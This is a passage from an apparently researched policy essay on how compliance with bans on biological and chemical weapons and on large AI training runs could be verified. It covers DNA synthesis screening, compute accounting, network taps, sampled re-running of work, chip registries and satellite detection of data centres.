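Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, under which members would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and submit to investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July of that year, and the talks collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not make cheats easier to catch and would put company and American biodefence secrets at risk.

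Mahley had a point that cheats are hard to catch. Fluegel explains that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so a visitor cannot immediately tell which a laboratory is working on. Defence research makes cheating even harder to identify. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built germ-weapon equipment to study the threat. The US government considered the work lawful, but American inspectors who found the same equipment in another country would probably have suspected a breach.

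Supporters of the protocol argued that visits could be useful without proving anyone innocent, because a cheating state would have to make its declarations, buildings and staff's accounts consistent with one another. When British and American officials toured some of Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, they saw far more capacity than civilian research needed and left convinced that the programme was offensive. But they knew where to go and what to look for because Pasechnik had told them.

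In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its topics. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, and that in August 2026 the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

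By the end of that month the members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Those agreements do not bind them if the whole text fails. The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December. Even if the members agree on the whole text, inspections would not begin soon, because the draft would only set up another group to discuss what verification might involve.

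President Trump had seemed to offer a way forward in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant, Fluegel reports, but the United States published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes the follow-up, a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. A senior American official suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and perhaps eventually support verification. He did not mention AI when he discussed verification itself in his last paragraph.

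Fluegel thinks AI could search public information for hints of a hidden programme but could not close the verification gap by itself. He valued the speech mainly as a sign that Washington might drop its long resistance to verification. The American questions in August suggest that some of that resistance remains.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Twenty-five years without a protocol give his view some support, but they are weaker evidence against agreements on things inspectors can count.

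### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The ban on chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997, has most of what the biological ban lacks.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members must declare | Nothing under the treaty itself; yearly reports by later agreement | Weapons, former weapons plants, and factories that handle listed chemicals |
| Routine inspections | None | At declared sites |
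| Inspections on demand | None; complaints go to the Security Council | Anywhere in a member state, though no member has ever asked for one |
| Destruction of stocks | Each state's own responsibility | Inspectors watch and confirm it |

The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The OPCW, its inspection body, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists by how useful they are for weapons and how common they are in industry. A factory that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical has to declare it. OPCW inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023.

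The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, although its factories would face inspections. The industry had helped design the inspections, and companies in a country that stayed out would have lost business because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-parties. An AI agreement that limited chip sales to non-parties would give states and companies a similar reason to join.

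The convention's strongest tool against a hidden programme is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, and the accused cannot refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can vote to stop it. No government has requested one. The accused can keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to 108 hours, long enough to remove some evidence. A government that makes an accusation may also reveal how its spies work, and if inspectors miss a real violation, the accusation has helped to clear the violator. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by having inspectors choose some sites at random, so no government has to accuse another.

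### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under threat of American air strikes and pressure from its ally Russia, it joined within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken away the last of them by mid-2014.

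Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. OPCW experts kept finding gaps in it, and Syria amended it repeatedly without closing them. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible, after which Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2021 OPCW members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than a hundred sites might have belonged to the programme, far more than he had declared.

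Inspectors noticed Syria's fraud within a few years, much sooner than outsiders established the truth about Biopreparat. The partial disarmament still helped, because Assad could no longer use the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons he gave up. Chemical attacks are an aggregate harm, so removing most of the stock prevents much of the harm. The same fraction of compliance could be useless against a weakest-link harm, since a government that handed over nine-tenths of its AI chips might still train a dangerous model with the rest.

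A violator planning an assassination needs so little nerve agent that inspectors checking factory accounts would not notice it missing. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. Within three years, attackers had poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and the dissident Alexei Navalny with nerve agents of a type that Soviet scientists had developed. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

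### Aum Shinrikyo

Both conventions bind states and leave it to each member to stop its own criminals. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, is the best-known test of what a rich group can do without state support. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

From 1990 the sect Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo, and as far as anyone knows nobody fell ill. Its nerve agent attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and thirteen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995, and injured thousands more. The sect had the intent, the money and the scientists for a biological weapon, but years of work did not produce one. It seems to have lacked practical laboratory skill, much of which people learn by working alongside someone who already has it.

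The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 support this explanation. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, though an independent review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, one man with long training and legitimate access carried out a deadly anthrax attack, which a wealthy sect had been unable to do.

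Police came close to preventing the Tokyo attack. Months earlier they had found traces of a nerve agent near the sect's compound, and they were about to raid it when the sect struck.

### The trial with 153 novices

Language models might supply some of the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. The research group Active Site tested this in a laboratory in mid-2025 and published the results in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Both groups attempted safe tasks chosen to resemble making a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

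These percentages correspond to only about four people in one group and five in the other, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to almost a tripling. The group with language models also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though this could have been chance. The trial is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

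SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that bad advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, held novices back. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because more accurate models might help novices succeed.

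Developers have released several generations of stronger models since mid-2025. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who have less to learn and might need help with only one or two difficult steps.

### DNA synthesis screening

Someone who cannot obtain a dangerous virus might try to build one from synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in 2002 scientists showed this was possible by making poliovirus, and that suppliers then began to look for ways to prevent misuse. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

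For most of that time screening has been voluntary, and one supplier that doesn't screen can undo the work of the others. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes this from inside a company that screens. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. This is a real-market example of premise 5. Gammack wants a law that covers every supplier.

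Members of the main industry consortium have long claimed to account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes. But a supplier that screens orders may still miss dangerous ones. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. Gammack warns that AI can help to redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the screening databases.

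*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught nine dangerous orders in ten, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time. A buyer who tried up to five suppliers would succeed 81% of the time if nobody reported refusals, but still only 28% of the time if every refusal reached the police and the first one led to an arrest.

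Reporting therefore makes a system with gaps much stronger, as long as buyers don't know where the gaps are. So Monrad and colleagues want the rules and public disclosures to leave buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

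- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen orders with approved software, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
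- A federal agency, NIST, will test the software and the suppliers instead of taking their word for it.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only them can carry on without screening. The buyers it leaves out are the most like Aum Shinrikyo, which did not depend on government grants.

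*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a buyer could split an order among suppliers so that none sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use. NIST has also received a lot of work without guaranteed funding. Esvelt still welcomes the policy and hopes suppliers will start to screen all their customers.

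Congress could close the main gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early next year. Large American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, presumably because it would also bind the competitors that undercut them.

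American law would still apply only within the United States. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in January that the European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill and that Britain would consider making it mandatory. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of foreign suppliers that want American customers. A foreign supplier that sells only in its own country could ignore this requirement.

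### What an AI agreement could copy

The wording of a ban partly determines whether anyone can check compliance. The biological convention defines what it bans mainly by purpose, which inspectors cannot see. The chemical convention also bans weapons by purpose, but it adds lists and quantities that inspectors can compare with a factory's records. A ban on "AI for hostile purposes" would be as hard to verify as the biological convention, whereas inspectors could measure compliance with a limit on training compute.

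Measurable limits also leave gaps. Syria did not have to declare its chlorine, because countries everywhere use it to purify water, but it dropped chlorine on its own towns. A small AI model could likewise do harm even if its training fell below every threshold.

Governments may find frontier AI much harder to give up than biological or chemical weapons, which most armies had found unreliable. The two conventions therefore probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI in general. They are a better guide to the narrow ban Koonin favours, on AI systems that design such weapons, because most states have already renounced the weapons.

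Screening DNA is also easier than screening the users of AI models. A supplier has to make and ship the DNA, so buyers need a supplier for every order. People who use a model on its developer's servers likewise need the developer each time, but people who have downloaded a model do not. A single open-weight release can therefore do more lasting damage to a system of checks than one careless DNA supplier, which the police can still close down.

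For pandemics, however, DNA screening offers protection even if a rule on AI fails, because someone with a defector's model may still need to order the DNA. A government could reduce the danger by enforcing screening at home, without knowing who trained the model or where. Screening would not stop someone who already had a dangerous germ or modified one without ordering DNA, so Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

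## Checking declared data centres

Premise 3 is that nobody finds the defector and stops it in time. A defector could break a limit on AI training in a data centre that it has reported to the verifier (a declared facility) or in one that it has not reported. Declared facilities are easier to check, because the verifier already knows where the chips are and only has to find out what they are being used for. If the verifier can do this reliably, a defector needs a second, secret set of chips.

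The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good test case because its limits are strict and specific. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, and one Nvidia H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if the chips averaged 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run.

| Training compute | What the draft does above this level | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 100,000 H100s |
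|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bans further training of existing models | 6 months | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Bans all training | 5 years | 7 hours |

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a monitored facility. As the table shows, this requirement protects the ban on the largest runs well but does little to protect the approval rule.

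A data centre with 100,000 H100s could break the ban within a working day, so monthly checks like those of nuclear inspectors would be far too slow. But breaking the ban would not in itself be a disaster, since DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can already download, took about four times the training compute the ban allows. The same data centre would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations, so a verifier that noticed within a few days could still interrupt a run of that size. That will offer less protection once better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

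The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. The council would also approve inspections on demand. Because it acts only by consensus, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites under the agreement as drafted, which an accused state cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Permanent monitoring of declared sites therefore matters more in this draft than inspections on demand.

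### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check AI projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips' own record of what they ran | A state may not trust a chip that its rival supplied |
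| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Analysts need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Third parties can hardly check it |

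Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several weak layers could also combine into a strong system. If each had only a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they worked independently, the six together would expose it 98% of the time. In practice they would not be fully independent, since a government that controls a site also controls the people who work there.

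The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

### Counting chips and operations

Inspectors can begin by visiting a site, counting its chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras. MIRI's *Summary* of a paper by Scher and Thiergart judges that this could start almost immediately with existing technology, provided inspectors can enter the rooms that hold the chips. The count shows that the declared chips are present, and cameras and seals help show that nobody has moved or opened them since. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper of June 2026, Cankaya would not rely on seals alone against a state with expert technicians, and proposes adding guards, sensors and random inspections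 of the equipment.

Compute accounting narrows down what the chips have computed by treating operations roughly as nuclear inspectors treat uranium. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the customers of a cloud provider:

compute used = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at 40% utilisation can perform about 10^24 operations (990 × 10^12 operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds × 1,000 chips). That customer could have carried out a training run at the draft's limit, but one who rented 100 chips for the same month could not have, even at full speed.

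According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing. The proposal for chip exports would have providers report each customer's total to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. Providers would also have to share information, since a customer can rent from several. A government could introduce this fairly soon for companies under its own laws. Under a treaty, the verifier would need its own measurements because it would be checking a rival state and could not simply accept the logs from that state's data centres.

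Small errors in the accounts can also hide a banned training run at a large site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year at 40% utilisation. A 1% error in its accounts could hide twelve training runs at the draft's limit. With that margin of error, yearly accounts can rule out a banned run only at sites with fewer than about 8,000 chips. At larger sites, the verifier has to check what the chips were doing.

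### Telling training from inference

The draft lets people go on using existing AI models. Running a finished model to answer questions, called inference, mostly uses the same chips as training, so a verifier needs to tell the two apart. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the split between training and inference among the things states can verify now or in the near future.

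*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a building's total electricity use is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. This supports Koonin's complaint that data centres all look alike from outside. Sensors attached to individual chips can distinguish much more.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23 hours of its electric current. Earlier researchers had programs learn the difference between training and inference from many examples of each. Those programs were right 97% or 98% of the time in ordinary tests, but in one case caught only 43% of training disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson instead recorded only the permitted work and had a monitor flag anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of cheating.

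On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among declared inference, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method requires a sensor on the owner's hardware, but the verifier doesn't have to see the model or its data. The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on during almost all later idle time.

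This preprint is promising, but it covers only a single chip and a very small model. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at the observed rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Verifiers could ignore most of them by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a frontier training run uses thousands of chips together. Nobody has yet shown how well that works in a real data centre.

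### Re-running samples of the work

A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. The owner declares which model each chip ran, with what inputs and results. The verifier reruns some of these computations on other hardware and compares the results. A match shows that the declared work is genuine. If genuine work accounts for nearly all of the chips' time, little time is left for undeclared work.

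The verifier can detect a large breach by re-running a small share of the owner's work. Suppose the owner divides its work into equal segments, and a forbidden training run takes up 300 of them, which the owner reports as other work. The verifier re-runs 1% of all segments, chosen at random. Each false segment has a 99% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the breach. If the breach took up only 30 segments, that chance would be about 26%.

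This assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running works nine times in ten, the probability of detection when checking 300 segments falls only to 93%. The verifier must also choose its sample after the owner has handed over a fixed record. Otherwise, the owner could prepare honest answers for the segments it knew the verifier would check.

Checking even 1% of tasks would be expensive at a site that does billions of them, but Cankaya points out that the number of checks matters more than the percentage. In the data centre with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 operations is about 0.08% of a year's work, and about 3,700 random checks would catch it with 95% probability. A run of 10^26 is about 8% of the year's work, and 36 checks would be enough. Large violations therefore take the fewest checks to find. To find them in time, the verifier has to spread its checks over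 the year instead of leaving them to an annual audit.

An exact comparison is hard because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the answer. To repeat a computation exactly, the verifier has to know the type of chip, the software version, how the owner divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reports reproducing one small model's output exactly, but has not solved the engineering problem of making the method fast enough.

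### Fixing the record with network taps

Re-running work is useful only if the owner cannot rewrite its records afterwards. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, can prevent this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Any change to the data would change its hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

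The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and ask for the matching data, which the owner must submit for a confidential check. The owner fails the check if any data is missing or doesn't match. The taps prove that the owner has handed over the original traffic, and re-running the work then shows whether that traffic came from permitted computing.

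The verifier needs enough access to install the taps and make sure that no connection bypasses them. Ordinary taps are already common, and the Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 of them to record trading data. Taps that two hostile states could both trust are still at the design stage. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value.

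This system suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, so taps around that group capture short, readable questions and answers. A large training run spreads across a whole data centre, and its chips constantly exchange huge quantities of numbers. The verifier must either put the whole run inside one ring of taps or sample traffic on very fast internal connections, a method engineers are still testing.

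Cankaya also suggests testing what is in a machine's memory. The verifier fills the memory with random data and then requests pieces of it at short notice. Correct, fast answers show that the memory has no room left for an undeclared model. Wiping the working memory of a group of machines this way would take tens of minutes, but nobody has yet shown that a network probe can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

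### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could keep a signed record of the programs it runs, which would spare inspectors much of the work with taps and meters. It could also report roughly where it is, because the time a signal takes to return from the chip limits how far away it can be. Baker and colleagues think these on-chip checks could eventually give the most detailed view of how owners use their chips, with the smallest margin of error. Inspectors might need fewer visits once the chips were in place.

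Chipmakers already sell chips with some of the necessary features, which are used to protect customers' data, but MIRI warns that these features were not built to resist a state with full control of the hardware. A new design would take years to reach data centres, and owners might have to replace the insecure chips they already have.

Getting both sides to trust the same chip is even harder. China would have to believe that an American chip contained no hidden spying function, and the United States would have to believe that China had not altered it. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He recommends giving up on mutually trusted AI chips and having each side use its own hardware to check the other's results.

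### A data centre that both sides trust

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes running the checks on confidential data in a data centre that both sides have verified. The centre would examine each country's records and show the other only whether that country had complied. Nuclear arms control offers a small precedent. American researchers built a sealed system that measures the radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail, so they learn nothing about the design.

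Cankaya would put a smaller version, perhaps only three racks of computers, inside each monitored facility. One set of machines would belong to the owner, one to the verifier and one to a third party. All three sets would repeat the same sample of work without any connection to the outside, and a result would leave the room only if all three produced the same one. Each party would then need to trust only its own machines.

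*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two other arrangements. The owner could repeat the work on its own machines inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it on its own machines inside an enclosure that the owner controls. In both cases, both sides have to guard the same enclosure.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. They show mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya calculates from published tests that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce proofs for about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion parameters. If no proof failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's answers broke the rules. Frontier models are far larger, and each proof for a model 100 times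 the size would take about ten times as long.

The pilots so far are small. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system of taps and re-running on one rack of H200s. Amodo develops this equipment, so it has an interest in the field's success. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Tests like these would be better evidence of whether the checks work than the designers' confidence.

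### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose that verifiers monitor 1,000 declared sites, two of which are breaking the rules. If the system flags 90% of violating sites and 1% of compliant ones, it will raise about ten false alarms and two correct ones.

| | Sites | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rules | 2 | 1.8 |
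| Complying | 998 | 10.0 |

Only 1.8 of the 11.8 alarms, or about 15%, are real, so a government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

Inspectors can reduce false accusations by checking a site again before accusing anyone. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 94% of the sites that fail both are real violators. However, the two checks together catch 81% of violators, compared with 90% for one check, because a violator has to fail both. Two similar power sensors would not be independent, since an unusual but lawful task could confuse both. Re-running a sample of the site's work would be a better second check.

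Cankaya adds that the verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. It could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the owner can always blame a malfunction, the system deters little, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on what the owner must disclose after an alarm, and what more it must disclose if the verifier isn't satisfied. These steps also have to be quick, because a month-long training run leaves time for a week's investigation but not for a dispute that lasts years, as some over nuclear inspections have.

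### Checking research

The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Chip monitoring cannot verify compliance with this ban, but it can help a little, because training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations may use only methods on an approved list. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar method in the training code has evidence that someone has been doing forbidden research.

For everything else, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so it is conceivable to keep track of them. Such a ban is still harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

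### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war. An agreement is possible only if the owner can safely give enough access to satisfy the verifier. Otherwise the talks fail, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint.

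For AI, the access that best verifies compliance also exposes the most information. Counting chips reveals how many a country has and where they are. Re-running a data centre's computations requires the model's weights and customers' requests, which a rival would like to steal. Hashes and sealed rooms ease this trade-off by letting the verifier check whether the rules were kept without seeing the weights or requests.

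Inspectors will inevitably know where a data centre is. A government that expects a war may regard a list of its largest data centres as a list of targets, and Iran's experience with nuclear inspections will not reassure it.

### Whether states would open their data centres

Critics of AI treaties object that no great power would allow these checks. Nuclear inspections exempt the nuclear powers' weapons plants, but an AI agreement could hardly exempt military sites, because a military data centre can train the same models as a commercial one.

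Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover even that. On these assumptions, they conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and colleagues say their draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. The two groups disagree in large part because the draft initially gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. States that refused this access would need the technology that Harack and colleagues want to develop first.

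Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose starting with measures to build confidence and openness, and adding the strict limits later. Some people in the industry and in Washington want to prepare for such an agreement. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, but neither proposal commits a government to opening a data centre.

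A joint trial would test the objection at modest cost. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, to try out methods for a treaty their governments had not yet ratified. The United States and China could do something similar with one commercial data centre each, running models that are already public. The critics would have a strong case if the two countries could not agree even to that. If they did agree, they would still have to show that the same checks worked at sites with real secrets.

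## Finding undeclared chips and projects

If inspectors can reliably check declared data centres, a state that wants to train a forbidden model has to train it elsewhere. It could leave some of its existing chips undeclared, buy more secretly, or rent them through a front company. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail. Inspectors can still monitor the chips they know about when fewer are needed to break the rules, but smaller hidden sites give fewer signs of their existence.

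### Following chips from the factory

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. A registry would record each AI chip when it is made, and owners would have to report every sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to confirm that the chips were there.

They doubt that a search for buildings would find every site that mattered. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide that. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. Searching would also waste effort and cause needless friction, because more than 80% of data centres' electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. Inspectors would often visit buildings with no AI chips, some of which run classified government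 networks. New chips, by contrast, all come from fewer than 20 factories.

Other records can help find chips that go missing after leaving the factory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking customs data for regions that import far more AI chips than their declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag unusually large purchases. Data centres also need many other specialised parts, so Baker and colleagues would use the records of the companies that supply them. All these records depend on honest sellers and customs officers. A smuggled chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer part.

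### Chips sold before an agreement

The hardest chips to track are those already sold, because nobody kept a central register of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

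Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in three days. A single defector is unlikely to have them all, but one with 1% of them could do the same in ten months.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find their existing chips and move them to monitored sites. If every new chip then went straight to a monitored site, the number of hidden chips could not grow, and governments would need to search only once.

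Governments could make the search easier by registering chip sales before they agree on anything else, since each year without a registry adds chips that somebody will later have to trace. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry in less than a year.

### What satellites can see

Imagery is most useful for large sites. The table shows what is visible from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each site would need to reach two amounts of training compute, again at 40% of peak speed.

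| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | 80 years |

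Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to a size of around 10,000 H100s. This estimate rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They say that a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

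A site with 1,000 H100s is easy to miss, but today it would take eight years to train a model using 10^26 operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, in two years the same site could train an equally capable model in about eleven months.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what an analyst can learn from satellite images of two known sites. One is a 100 MW data centre that Khazna was building at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something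 else by "steel structures".

The other site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which has about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst judged from the size of one electrical substation that it could supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the local utility's figures. Epoch's method, which uses the number and type of cooling units, gave an estimate of 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, and the published figure was 300 MW. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After local people complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

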